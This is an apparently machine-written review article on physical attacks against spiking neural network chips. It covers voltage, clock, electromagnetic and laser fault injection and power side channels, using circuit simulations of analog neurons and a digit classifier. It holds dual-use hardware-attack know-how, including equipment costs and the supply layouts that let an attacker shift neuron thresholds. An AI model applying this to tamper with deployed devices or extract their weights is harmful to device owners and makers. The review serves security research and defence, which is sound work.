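# Fault-injection and side-channel attacks on spiking neural network hardware

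## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and physical attacks

A spiking neural network (SNN) is a neural network whose units exchange brief pulses, called spikes, and carry information in their timing or rate. Neuromorphic chips run such networks in hardware. Much of their circuitry stays idle until a spike arrives, so they draw little power, and engineers favour them for battery-powered devices such as wearables, sensors and robots. Once these devices leave their makers' control, anyone who picks one up can reach the chip's power supply line and, with more effort, the silicon inside the package.

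Physical attacks exploit that access. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or exposes it to an electromagnetic pulse or light, so that it computes or stores something wrong. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a physical by-product of the computation, such as power draw or electromagnetic emission, to infer the information it carries. Both techniques come from cryptography. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) traces fault attacks to 1997, when Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that faults could break an implementation of the RSA cipher. A neuromorphic chip offers other targets: the network's connection strengths, its neurons' firing thresholds, and any hardware safeguards, such as locks that stop the chip from learning, limits on connection strengths, or watchdog circuits that force a safe state.

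### The spiking neuron

Most work on spiking hardware uses the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It keeps a running total of its input, the membrane potential, and the total leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the potential drops. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, give the model in discrete time steps. For a single neuron it comes to:

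$$v_t = \sum_i w_i\, s_{i,t} + \beta\, v_{t-1} - \theta\, z_{t-1}$$

$$z_t = 1 \text{ if } v_t \geq \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $v_t$ is the neuron's membrane potential at step $t$, $z_t$ is 1 if the neuron fires at that step, and $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if input neuron $i$ fires at that step. The weight $w_i$ sets how much one spike from $i$ changes the potential. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old potential that carries over to the next step. The last term subtracts the threshold $\theta$ after the neuron fires.

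For example, a neuron with $\beta$ = 0.9 and a threshold of 1.0 has two inputs, A with weight 0.4 and B with weight 0.5. At step one, A fires and brings the potential to 0.4. At step two, the potential decays to 0.36, and B fires and raises it to 0.86, still below the threshold. At step three, the potential decays to 0.774, and A fires again and raises it to 1.174, so the neuron spikes. With no further input, the potential then decays to 1.057, and the reset subtracts the threshold, leaving 0.057. The timing of the inputs matters because of the leak. If ten quiet steps separate the first input spike from the second, the same three input spikes bring the potential to only 0.96, and the neuron does not spike.

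An attacker can alter this outcome without changing the inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 makes the neuron fire at step two instead of step three. If the attacker instead cuts A's weight to 0.2 and leaves the threshold unchanged, the potential peaks at 0.81 and the neuron does not fire.

Analog circuits follow the same dynamics in continuous time:

$$\tau_{mem} \frac{dv}{dt} = -(v(t) - v_{rest}) + I(t)$$

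where $v_{rest}$ is the level to which the potential settles without input, $\tau_{mem}$ sets the speed of the leak, and $I(t)$ is the summed input in the units of $v$. After a spike the potential returns to a reset value and stays there for a short refractory period.

Connections with positive weights are excitatory and push the receiving neuron towards its threshold, while those with negative weights are inhibitory and push it away. If an inhibitory input with weight −0.3 had fired at step three of the example, the potential would have reached 0.87 and the neuron would not have spiked. In some networks, whole neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* uses one such network, a digit classifier by Diehl and Cook, as its test network. A layer of excitatory neurons receives the image as spike trains, and each of them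 drives one inhibitory neuron. That inhibitory neuron suppresses every excitatory neuron except the one that triggered it, so an excitatory neuron that fires early makes the others less likely to fire. The thresholds in this network also adapt, rising with spikes and then decaying.

Many neuromorphic chips can change their own weights during operation, which is known as plasticity. The usual rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), under which the change in a weight depends on the time between the spikes of the two neurons it joins. With $\Delta t$ as the size of that gap, a common form is:

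$$\Delta w = +\eta_{post}\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_t} \text{ if the sending neuron fires first}$$

$$\Delta w = -\eta_{pre}\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_t} \text{ if the receiving neuron fires first}$$

The two learning rates $\eta$ set the size of a step, and $\tau_t$ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap between spikes grows. The digit classifier above uses 0.01 for $\eta_{post}$ and 0.0001 for $\eta_{pre}$. If $\tau_t$ is 20 milliseconds, a connection's weight rises by about 0.0078 when the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds before the receiver, and by about 0.0014 when it fires 40 milliseconds before. When the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds after the receiver, the weight falls by only about 0.00008. Because the rule depends only on spikes, a disturbance that alters when neurons fire also alters what the chip learns, and the altered weights remain after the disturbance ends.

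### Analog and digital chips

In an analog neuron, the membrane potential is the voltage on a capacitor, and the threshold is also a voltage. The Axon Hillock circuit, an old and widely copied design, feeds its input current onto a capacitor until the voltage passes the switching point of two inverters in series. The output then jumps to the supply voltage, and a transistor drains the capacitor. Another common design uses a comparator, whose threshold the designer sets explicitly. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* simulates both with a 1-volt supply and a half-volt threshold. Both circuits derive the threshold from the supply voltage rather than storing it in memory. In the Axon Hillock circuit it also depends on the transistors, and in the comparator design a pair of resistors divides the supply voltage to produce it. An attacker who changes the supply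 voltage can therefore move the threshold while every part of the circuit still works as designed.

A digital neuron stores its potential and threshold as binary numbers and compares them with logic. Lowering the supply voltage slightly doesn't change either number. To cause an error, an attacker must disturb the circuit strongly enough, or at the right instant, to make a logic path miss its deadline or flip a memory bit. The size of the error depends on which bit changes. In an 8-bit threshold, the lowest bit is worth 1 and the highest 128, so one flip may be harmless or may silence the neuron. Sustained supply shifts are therefore mostly suited to analog neurons, where they can move many thresholds at once by a modest amount. Attacks on digital neurons generally need brief, well-timed or well-aimed faults, which produce discrete errors.

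The large research chips are mostly digital. Pavanello, Vatajelu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic hardware design and reliability from traditional CMOS to emerging technologies*, review several:

- SpiNNaker uses ordinary ARM processors to simulate the neurons, so a threshold there is a variable in a program.
- IBM's TrueNorth implements a million neurons in digital gates that communicate asynchronously.
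- Intel's Loihi has 128 cores with 1,024 LIF neurons each, plus circuitry for STDP and other local learning rules.
- ODIN is far smaller, with 256 neurons on less than a tenth of a square millimetre.

BrainChip sells the Akida AKD1000. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) describes it as a 28-nanometre chip with 80 processing units, weights of 1 to 4 bits and on-chip STDP. Each unit has 100 kilobytes of local memory, of which 40 hold weights, according to *Enabling Efficient Processing of Spiking Neural Networks with On-Chip Learning* (2025). Because each weight has so few bits, a single bit flip can change it greatly. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight shifts its value by about half the range.

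The best-known chips with analog neurons, such as Stanford's Neurogrid and Heidelberg's BrainScaleS-2, come from universities. Attack studies on analog neurons have mostly simulated generic circuits rather than these chips, so it is hard to say how well their numerical results apply to any particular chip.

Memristive designs and FPGAs also recur in the attack literature. Memristive designs store each weight as the conductance of a device whose resistance depends on its electrical history. Each device in a grid passes a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column sum, so the grid physically performs multiplication and addition. Conductance cannot be negative, so Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues model a signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. Many prototypes run on FPGAs, chips whose digital logic can be reconfigured. Most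 of the FPGA designs compared by Pavanello and colleagues have between 1,000 and 1,800 neurons and classify handwritten digits. An FPGA can add or remove its learning circuits while it runs, and removing them would serve as a crude plasticity lock.

### How attackers inject faults

Breier and Hou asked whether fault injection works outside well-funded laboratories, and compared the access, money and precision that the main techniques require. Their targets were conventional processors, microcontrollers and FPGAs. The comparison is roughly as follows.

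| Method | Access | Equipment cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch or supply shift | The supply line; on some processors, software control of power management is enough | Lowest, from tens of dollars | Low in space: the disturbance reaches everything on that supply |
| Clock glitch | The external clock signal; does not work on chips that generate their own clock | Low, around a hundred dollars | Good in time, low in space |
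| Electromagnetic pulse | A probe near the package; no wiring, and usually no need to open the package | A few hundred dollars for home-built devices, about 30,000 for a full set-up | Fairly local and repeatable |
| Laser | The bare silicon, after removal of the package and sometimes thinning of the chip | Usually around 100,000 dollars, though one group built a set-up for under 500 | Highest, down to a chosen bit |

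The cost of equipment can understate the difficulty of an attack. Researchers have broken the security enclaves of both Intel and AMD processors by voltage glitching with a circuit board costing about 30 dollars, but Breier and Hou add that such attacks need deep knowledge of the processor. The access column can also be misleading, because several voltage attacks on phones and PCs run entirely in software, on processors that let a program set their voltage and frequency. Whether software can control a neuromorphic device's supply voltage in this way depends on the system around the chip.

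Even precise laser attacks have limits. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), which compares fault-injection methods on conventional neural networks in small devices, reports that an early laser attack needed 5 to 15 faults to make a network misclassify, and that it worked less well as the network gained neurons. The paper rates a method as precise only if the attacker can reproduce the change to the data. Less precise methods may still be enough if the attacker only wants the network to fail.

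How long a fault lasts depends on where it occurs. A wrong value in a register, a small store that holds values between logic steps, disappears almost at once. A flipped bit in SRAM, the working memory where Akida holds its weights, persists until something overwrites it. A change in flash memory alters the program. In a spiking network, a register fault might lose one spike, while an SRAM fault could distort every later decision that uses the affected weight.

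### How side channels carry information

A side-channel attacker measures the chip without changing its behaviour, recording a trace of its power draw or emissions over time. Spiking hardware works only when spikes arrive, which saves energy but also ties its power draw to the data. On Akida, for example, dynamic power depends on the amount of synaptic activity and not the clock frequency, according to *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*.

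Attackers usually need statistics to extract secrets from traces. In correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker feeds the chip known inputs and records many traces. For each possible value of a secret weight, the attacker predicts how power should vary from trace to trace, often by counting the ones in the binary result of a calculation. The value whose predictions best match the measured variation is probably right. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. In profiling, the attacker first learns what the signal looks like on a reference device, then matches the target's traces against it.

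Someone trying to steal a model can buy one unit of the product and measure it for as long as they like. If the maker loads the same weights into every unit, anything they learn about the weights from that unit applies to all the others.

### What the attacker knows

Fault injection is an active attack and side-channel measurement is a passive one, although an attacker can combine them by injecting faults and then studying the response. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows beforehand. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual terms for this. A white-box attacker knows the whole system. A gray-box attacker knows part of it, for example the hardware specification but not the weights. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

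Physical access blurs the black-box category. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* describes a black-box attacker who knows nothing about the network but controls the power supply of the entire system, which is much more access than seeing inputs and outputs. Six of the paper's seven attacks are white-box. They disturb particular layers or input circuits, so the attacker must know where these are on the chip and be able to target them, presumably with a laser. The seventh attack requires only control of the supply line, so it is the most plausible one against a device in a stranger's possession.

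Weight extraction tends to start from gray-box knowledge. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a sceptical study of power analysis on conventional networks, observes that earlier extraction attacks assume unrestricted physical access, and that the attacker must know the architecture, including the number and types of layers, before recovering any weights. This requirement may be modest for a commercial chip with public documentation and a common network design, but with a custom network the attacker would first have to recover the architecture by other means.

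### Grades of evidence

Claims about these attacks rest on very different kinds of work, and four grades cover nearly all of it.

Circuit simulation computes a circuit's currents and voltages from models of its transistors. Researchers can use it to find how far a neuron's threshold moves when the supply voltage changes, but only for the circuit and fabrication process in the model. In a software simulation of the network, they change a parameter, such as every threshold in a layer, and measure the accuracy, but this doesn't show whether anyone could cause that change physically. *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* combines a 65-nanometre circuit simulation of neurons with a digit classifier in a Python library. The researchers transfer the threshold shifts from the circuit simulation to the classifier themselves. This link is reasonable, but no one has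 tested it on hardware.

Simulation can exaggerate a threat, but it can also help find the limits of a side-channel attack. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* runs its attack on noise-free traces that contain exactly the information the chip would reveal under the leakage model. Real measurements are always noisier, so an attack that struggles on these traces is unlikely to do well on a physical chip. Errors are a particular problem because the attack extracts weights one at a time, and one wrong value can corrupt later ones.

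Measurements on an FPGA include the effects of real noise, wiring and instruments. In the survey's main example for spiking networks, Goswami, Das and Suri measured the power draw of SNNs on an FPGA and found that it varied with the number of firing neurons and the sign of the weights. They began with a two-layer network and extended the method to convolutional networks for images of clothing. An FPGA spreads a design over general-purpose logic, so its leakage and its response to glitches will differ from those of a dedicated chip. It also has no analog neurons. The highest grade of evidence is measurement on a fabricated neuromorphic chip.

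Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues reviewed literature from January 2014 to June 2026 and concluded that power leakage is the physical threat with the best empirical support. Much of that support, however, comes from FPGA implementations and from accelerators for conventional networks. The evidence for fault injection is weaker. They found that direct demonstrations on fabricated neuromorphic platforms remain limited, and that most of the evidence comes from device simulation, behavioural studies or isolated prototypes. They also list Loihi, TrueNorth and memristive arrays as platforms to which researchers have not yet extended the attacks.

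Little seems to have changed since. In July 2026, Sapui, Pal and Tahoori of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented *FlexSpy*, a study of power leakage from analog spiking circuits on flexible substrates, but their traces come from circuit simulation. The October study by Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues examines model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs typical inputs from a trained network's responses. In their simulated memristive networks, disturbing the neuron thresholds made the reconstructions up to 51.8 per cent more similar to the real images, while noise in the weights made them worse. This suggests that a fault could leak private data as well as reduce accuracy, though the researchers say they do not demonstrate a way to inject such a fault into a chip.

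Faults have been measured in spiking hardware, but the measurements come from reliability research. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes tests that exposed an FPGA version of ODIN to a neutron beam to measure how bit flips in its neurons and connections affect classification. The researchers chose an FPGA whose configuration survives radiation so that they could attribute errors to the spiking processor. The paper also mentions initial radiation studies on Loihi. Such tests establish that stray bit flips are a real concern in a working spiking processor. However, a neutron beam strikes at random, and an attacker would still have to show that a laser or a glitch generator can reach the same bits on purpose.

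## How supply voltage shifts an analog neuron's threshold

Nagarajan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, simulated two analog neurons and the circuit that feeds them current. In this 65-nanometre simulation, they varied the supply from 0.8 to 1.2 volts, 20 per cent either side of its normal level, and measured the threshold, the input current and the time a neuron takes to fire. Their longer paper, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, gives the same circuit results.

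### The axon hillock neuron

The input current charges a 1-picofarad membrane capacitor, whose voltage drives the first of the circuit's two inverters. An inverter has two transistors, a pull-up that connects its output to the supply and a pull-down that connects it to ground. As the input voltage rises, the pull-up weakens and the pull-down strengthens. The neuron's threshold is the input voltage at which the two are equally strong and the output flips.

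The lower transistor's strength depends on the voltage between the input and ground, while the upper one's depends on the voltage between the supply and the input. If an attacker lowers the supply, only the upper transistor weakens, so the two balance at a lower input voltage. The textbook formula for the switching point is:

$$V_{M} = \frac{V_{DD} - |V_{tp}| + r\,V_{tn}}{1 + r}$$

Here $V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage, $V_{tp}$ and $V_{tn}$ are the voltages at which the upper and lower transistors turn on, and $r$ measures the lower transistor's strength relative to the upper. With evenly matched transistors, the switching point is half the supply voltage. In the simulation, lowering the supply to 0.8 volts reduced the threshold by 17.91 per cent, from 0.5 to about 0.41 volts, and raising the supply to 1.2 volts increased the threshold by 16.76 per cent, to about 0.58 volts.

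Some neurons run on supply voltages so low that their transistors never fully turn on. *A 4-fJ/Spike Artificial Neuron in 65 nm CMOS Technology* (Sourikopoulos, Hedayat and colleagues, 2017) derives a switching point for these neurons at the middle of the supply range, plus or minus an offset. The offset depends on the ratio of the two transistors' conductances, and a tenfold ratio moves it by about 50 millivolts. In these neurons too, changing the supply voltage shifts the switching point.

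The supply voltage also affects the membrane after it crosses the threshold. The second inverter's output jumps from zero to the full supply voltage, and a feedback capacitor passes part of that jump back to the membrane. Because the feedback capacitor is also 1 picofarad, the membrane jumps by half the supply voltage. The output then turns on a reset transistor, which drains the membrane back to the switching point. The output then drops to zero, and the feedback capacitor pulls the membrane down by half the supply voltage. Each new cycle therefore begins half the supply voltage below the threshold, whatever the threshold is.

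In steady firing, then, the distance the membrane has to climb depends on the supply and the capacitors, and the threshold drops out. Yao and Basu (2016), in *VLSI Extreme Learning Machine*, who built a chip with neurons of this type, give the firing rate for small input currents as

$$f \approx \frac{I}{C_{b}\,V_{DD}}$$

where $I$ is the input current and $C_b$ the feedback capacitor. In the simulated neuron the two ways of counting nearly agree. With the supply at 0.8 volts and the current unchanged, a neuron starting from zero fires about 18 per cent sooner, and the gaps between its later spikes shrink by 20 per cent. The difference does matter to a designer, because holding the threshold constant would not by itself hold this neuron's firing rate constant.

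### The voltage-amplifier neuron

The second circuit, the comparator design, uses a five-transistor amplifier that switches when the membrane voltage exceeds a reference voltage. *Neuromorphic Analog Implementation of Neural Engineering Framework-Inspired Spiking Neuron for High-Dimensional Representation* describes the design as an enhancement of the axon hillock neuron, with control over the refractory period and the spike's rise, width and fall.

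The membrane capacitor here is 10 picofarads, and a leak transistor slowly drains it. When the membrane voltage passes the reference, the amplifier's output rises to the supply voltage and drives two inverters. The first inverter turns on a transistor that pulls the membrane up to the supply voltage, which forms the spike. The second charges a 20-picofarad capacitor. Once that capacitor's voltage is high enough, it turns on a reset transistor that pulls the membrane to zero and holds it there until the 20-picofarad capacitor has discharged.

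A comparator of this kind would largely ignore the supply if its reference stayed still. In the simulated circuit, however, two resistors make the reference by dividing the supply:

$$V_{thr} = V_{DD}\,\frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

The resistors set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the supply voltage, here one half. With an ideal divider, changing the supply by 20 per cent in either direction would shift the threshold by the same percentage. The simulated threshold moved less, by −18.01 and +17.14 per cent, presumably because the amplifier's switching point also changes a little with its supply.

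These two neurons set their thresholds in quite different ways but are almost equally sensitive to supply voltage. The weakness comes from setting the threshold relative to the supply, so a threshold set by a supply-independent reference would not have it.

### The input current

A neuron's firing time also depends on how fast its input charges the membrane. Nagarajan and colleagues' driver is a current mirror, in which a resistor sets the current through one transistor and a second transistor with the same gate voltage copies it. A third transistor switches the copied current on and off as spikes arrive. At a supply of 1 volt, the driver delivers 25-nanosecond pulses of 200 nanoamps. The current falls by 32 per cent to 136 nanoamps at 0.8 volts, and rises by 32 per cent to 264 nanoamps at 1.2 volts.

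The current changes by more than the supply does because the resistor receives only what the transistor leaves over. In the usual form of this circuit the current is

$$I = \frac{V_{DD} - V_{GS}}{R}$$

where $V_{GS}$, the transistor's gate voltage, hardly moves. The reported figures fit a gate voltage of about 0.375 volts, which leaves 0.625 across the resistor. Taking 0.2 volts from the supply takes nearly all of it from those 0.625, and that is a cut of 32 per cent.

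### What happens to the firing time

An ideal integrator, with no leak and no reset time, reaches its threshold after

$$t = \frac{C \times V_{thr}}{I}$$

In the axon hillock neuron, the input current charges both 1-picofarad capacitors as the voltage climbs to the threshold, so $C$ is 2 picofarads. With a threshold of 0.5 volts and a steady 200 nanoamps, the neuron fires after 5 microseconds. Lowering the threshold by 18 per cent shortens this to 4.1 microseconds. Cutting the current by 32 per cent instead lengthens it to 7.35 microseconds, an increase of 47 per cent. With both changes, the neuron fires after 6.03 microseconds, about 21 per cent later than normal.

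The table sets these estimates beside the simulated times.

| What changes | Supply | Ideal integrator | Axon hillock, simulated | Voltage amplifier, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 0.8 V | 18% sooner | 17.91% sooner | 17.05% sooner |
| Threshold only | 1.2 V | 17% later | 16.76% later | 23.53% later |
| Current only | 0.8 V | 47% later | 53.7% later | 14.5% later |
| Current only | 1.2 V | 24% sooner | 24.7% sooner | 6.7% sooner |
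| Both | 0.8 V | 21% later | – | – |
| Both | 1.2 V | 12% sooner | – | – |

The axon hillock neuron behaves much like the ideal integrator. Its one clear departure, 53.7 per cent instead of 47 at 0.8 volts, is what a small leak would produce. A leak takes the same amount from every input, so a weak input loses a larger share. A constant loss of about 17 nanoamps would explain the 53.7 per cent and would give 26 per cent at 1.2 volts, near the simulated 24.7.

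When only the input current changes, the voltage-amplifier neuron's timing shifts by less than a third of what the integrator predicts. This may be because the reported time covers the whole interval between spikes, including the refractory period, which the input current does not affect. If about 70 per cent of the interval were refractory, the integrator would predict shifts close to the simulated 14.5 and 6.7 per cent. The refractory period could also explain why the neuron still responds strongly to its own supply. The 20-picofarad capacitor charges towards the supply voltage, so a higher supply would lengthen its discharge as well as raise the threshold. This is an inference from the published figures, and the measured waveform of a real circuit could easily disprove it.

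These figures assume that the supply stays at its new level. A brief glitch has a more limited effect. In the 5-microsecond example, if the input current drops to 136 nanoamps for 1 microsecond, the spike is delayed by only 0.32 microseconds. A brief dip in the threshold makes the neuron fire early only if the membrane is already above 0.41 volts, which is true for the last 0.9 microseconds of the climb.

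### Separate and shared supplies

A lower supply voltage can speed neurons up or slow them down, depending on which circuits share the supply. Nagarajan and colleagues consider two layouts. In the first, the drivers and neurons have separate supplies, which they think is possible where, for example, the synapses are memristors and the neurons are built from conventional transistors. In the second, the whole network shares one supply, which is likely if it is built entirely from conventional transistors.

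With separate supplies, an attacker can choose whether the neurons fire sooner or later. Lowering the neurons' supply makes them fire about 18 per cent sooner, and lowering the drivers' supply makes them take about half as long again to fire. Lowering a shared supply has both effects, but the drop in current has the larger one, so the neurons fire later. To make them fire sooner, the attacker has to raise the shared supply, and a 20 per cent rise makes them fire only about 12 per cent sooner. The simulations did not include a time to spike for the shared case. Using the simulated 53.7 per cent delay from lowering the drivers' supply, instead of the ideal 47 per cent, would put the shared-supply delay at about 26 per cent.

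The layout therefore changes both the size and the sign of the shift, and knowing only that the chip contains analog neurons is not enough to predict either. A defender who fits a constant-output driver but leaves the threshold as it was removes the effect that opposed the threshold shift, so a low supply again makes the neurons fire early. Partial cancellation in timing does not make a network safe either, since the digit classifier's accuracy still collapsed in the team's shared-supply simulation.

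The researchers assume that a focused laser beam could disturb the voltage around one group of neurons on a single-supply chip, much as if that group had its own supply. They also assume that the capacitance of the power wiring would keep the disturbance from spreading. They tested neither assumption. Their neurons connect directly to the voltage that the attacker controls, whereas many chips have an internal regulator between the supply pin and the circuits, which would absorb part of a slow shift.

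### Measurements on fabricated neurons

Measurements support the second half of the argument, that the threshold affects the neuron's timing. On the chips in *A scalable neural network emulator with MRAM-based mixed-signal circuits*, the integration time rose in proportion to the threshold voltage, although individual chips differed by nearly 60 nanoseconds. In *Versatile CMOS Analog LIF Neuron for Memristor-Integrated Neuromorphic Circuits* (2024), raising the threshold reduced the measured firing rate for weak inputs, while lowering it made the neuron more sensitive to them, but its rate then levelled off early.

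That neuron also has a separate bias voltage that sets its output pulse length and refractory period. Raising this voltage from 0.8 to 1.1 volts increased the maximum firing rate from 20 to 92 kilohertz. Analog neurons typically need several bias voltages, and any derived from the supply will change with it.

The measurements closest to the simulated attack come from Yao and Basu, who were testing robustness rather than studying an attack. Their chip, made in a much older 0.35-micrometre process, has 128 axon hillock neurons and uses random differences between its transistors as fixed input weights. The chip counts each neuron's spikes over a set time, and a separate FPGA combines the counts using trained weights. Yao and Basu tied the analog and digital supplies together, so their experiment covers the shared-supply case.

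Across supplies of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 volts, the spike counts varied by up to 22.7 per cent. The system then approximated a mathematical curve, using weights trained at 1 volt. The error was 0.045 at 1 volt, 0.154 at 1.2 volts and 0.592 at 0.8 volts. A 20 per cent drop in the supply voltage increased the error far more than a 20 per cent rise did, with no change to the input or the weights in either case.

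The size of the variation fits the formula $f \approx I/(C_b V_{DD})$. At constant input current, the formula predicts counts 25 per cent higher at 0.8 volts than at 1 volt, and 17 per cent lower at 1.2 volts. It is fair to assume a constant current here because the chip scales its input currents from a fixed reference current. A shared supply should therefore produce little of the cancellation that Nagarajan and colleagues' driver would produce.

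Stronger inputs complicate matters. The reset also takes time, and Yao and Basu include it in a fuller formula:

$$f = \frac{I\,(I_{rst} - I)}{I_{rst}\,C_b\,V_{DD}}$$

The reset current $I_{rst}$ shrinks when the supply voltage falls. In a circuit simulation, a neuron with a weak input fires faster at 0.8 volts than at 1 volt, but it reaches a lower maximum rate, and does so at a smaller input. A drop in supply voltage can therefore speed up the weakly driven neurons in a layer and slow down the strongly driven ones.

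Even so, most of the measured change was common to all the neurons. Chen, Yao and Basu (2015), in *A 128 channel Extreme Learning Machine based Neural Decoder*, had proposed treating a supply fluctuation as a single factor that multiplies every neuron's output and can be removed by dividing each output by the layer's total. When Yao and Basu applied this normalization to their measurements, the variation fell from 22.7 to 4.2 per cent, and the error stayed between 0.063 and 0.076 at all three voltages. The normalization works against a shift that affects the whole chip, but a disturbance confined to some of the neurons would not cancel in the same way.

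Neurons designed for extremely low power can react much more strongly, and in the opposite direction. Sourikopoulos and colleagues built one in a 65-nanometre process to run on 200 millivolts. It follows the Morris-Lecar model, which describes nerve cells in more biological detail than the leaky integrate-and-fire model. At such low voltages, a transistor's current depends exponentially on its gate voltage, and the gate voltages follow the supply. The measured firing rate of a simplified version grew about tenfold for every 100 millivolts added to the supply. At that slope, a 20 per cent rise, or 40 millivolts, makes the neuron fire about 2.5 times as fast. A second version, closer to a biological neuron, produced no spikes below 200 millivolts because its transistors no longer amplified enough, so a small drop in the supply is enough to silence it.

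Lowering the supply voltage can also change the shape of the spike. In *Reliability Analyses of Ultra-Low Voltage Analog Spiking Neurons*, Brandsteert, Van Brandt and Flandre observed a dramatic loss of the usual waveform in a simplified Morris-Lecar neuron at reduced supply voltages.

Real analog neurons do respond to their supply voltage, by anywhere from about a fifth to several-fold. However, these measurements are of spike counts and firing rates, not the threshold, and they come from circuits that differ from the two in the attack simulations. They suggest that the simulated 18 per cent figure is believable for its own circuit but a poor guide to any other.

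### Memristor, ferroelectric and phase-change neurons

*Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* extends the argument to neurons that store their membrane potential in a material. These neurons could be smaller and use less power than those built from tens of transistors. In a memristor neuron, each input pulse raises the device's conductance. When the conductance reaches a critical value, the neuron fires, and a reset pulse returns it to its initial state. In a ferroelectric neuron, pulses create small regions of reversed polarisation until there are enough to flip the whole layer abruptly. In a phase-change neuron, pulses gradually crystallise a glassy region until its conductance suddenly jumps.

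In each case, the rate of progress depends on the height of the voltage pulses, and the researchers cite earlier device studies for the ferroelectric and phase-change examples. They reason that changing the supply voltage would change the pulse height and make the neurons fire faster or slower. For memristor neurons, they add that the reset pulse also depends on the supply, so a shifted supply could leave the device incompletely reset. That error might carry over into the next cycle, which would not happen in an ideal integrator.

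This is an argument by analogy, and the researchers neither simulated nor measured any of these neurons under a changed supply. It assumes that pulse height depends on the supply, which needs testing because a driver with a regulated output would keep the height constant. If the assumption holds, these neurons should fire later as the supply falls. Unlike in the two transistor circuits, their threshold is mostly a property of the material, so a lower supply would weaken the pulses without lowering the threshold. They would therefore lack the partial cancellation that a shared supply gives the axon hillock neuron.

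## What shifted thresholds do to a network's accuracy

A neuron that fires 18 per cent early does not necessarily make a network misclassify an image. If all the neurons speed up together, the same ones may still respond most strongly to it. To estimate the loss of accuracy, Nagarajan and colleagues applied the shifts from their circuit simulation to the digit classifier. Their conference paper covers five attacks, and the longer journal version, *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, covers seven.

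### The digit classifier

The team attacked the network that Diehl and Cook (2015) introduced in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*. It learns to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each pixel has its own input neuron, which fires at random times, but more often for brighter pixels. Every input neuron connects to every excitatory neuron, and only these connections learn. When an excitatory neuron fires, STDP makes its weights more like the current image, while its inhibitory partner suppresses the other excitatory neurons. Over many images, each excitatory neuron learns to respond to one typical digit shape.

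The experimenters use labels only after training, to assign each excitatory neuron the digit it responds to most. To classify a new image, they average the firing rates of the neurons assigned to each digit and pick the digit with the highest average.

Nagarajan and colleagues built their copy of Diehl and Cook's network in BindsNET, a Python library for simulating spiking networks. Hazan, Saunders and colleagues (2018), who wrote the library, call its version of the network slightly simplified in their paper *BindsNET*. With 100 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, the copy classified 75.92 per cent of images correctly without an attack. Diehl and Cook's original reached 82.9 per cent with 100 excitatory neurons and 95 per cent with 6,400.

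### The seven attacks

All the reported attacks take place during training. The table numbers them as the journal article does and gives the worst case for each. For attack 6, it gives the losses from disturbing a quarter of the training.

| Attack | What changes | Size of change | Reported loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input spikes | −30% | 1.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | Gap between reset level and threshold, both layers | +30% | 2.7% | 73.9% |
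| 3 | Threshold, excitatory layer | −20% | 7.32% | 70.4% |
| 4 | Threshold, inhibitory layer | −20% | 84.52% | 11.8% |
| 5 | Threshold, both layers | −20% | 85.65% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Threshold, for a quarter of training: excitatory / inhibitory / both | Worst case for each | 28% / 30% / 32% | 54.7% / 53.1% / 51.6% |
| 7 | Whole supply: input spikes and thresholds | Supply varied | 84.93% | 11.4% |

The largest losses must be shares of the baseline accuracy, because a network with 75.92 per cent accuracy cannot lose 85.65 percentage points. An 85.65 per cent cut leaves 10.9 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The last column treats every loss as a share of the baseline. The smaller losses could conceivably be percentage points, but that would change little. A fall of 7.32 points would leave 68.6 per cent accuracy instead of 70.4.

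It is uncertain whether attack 1 changed the input spikes at all, so its result may not show that weaker spikes hardly matter. The researchers altered a variable called theta, which they define as the voltage change per input spike. In BindsNET's *Neural model specifications*, however, theta is the amount by which a neuron's adaptive threshold has risen, and the journal article's own parameter list uses the same symbol for the size of one step in that rise, 0.05 millivolts. If the researchers reduced this step by 30 per cent, to 0.035 millivolts, the 1.9 per cent loss in accuracy is poor evidence about input spikes. If they did weaken the spikes, the excitatory neurons' adaptive thresholds could explain the small loss, because a neuron that fires less often also has a lower threshold, which offsets some of the lost input.

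For attack 2, the team varied the gap by up to 50 per cent in either direction. They attribute the 2.7 per cent loss to the learning rule, STDP. A neuron with a larger gap fires later, which lengthens the time between the input spikes and its own. STDP then changes the weights less, so the network needs more training to reach the same accuracy. This explanation is reasonable, but the worst result came at +30 per cent, not +50, so part of the loss may be ordinary variation between training runs.

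### Why inhibition matters so much

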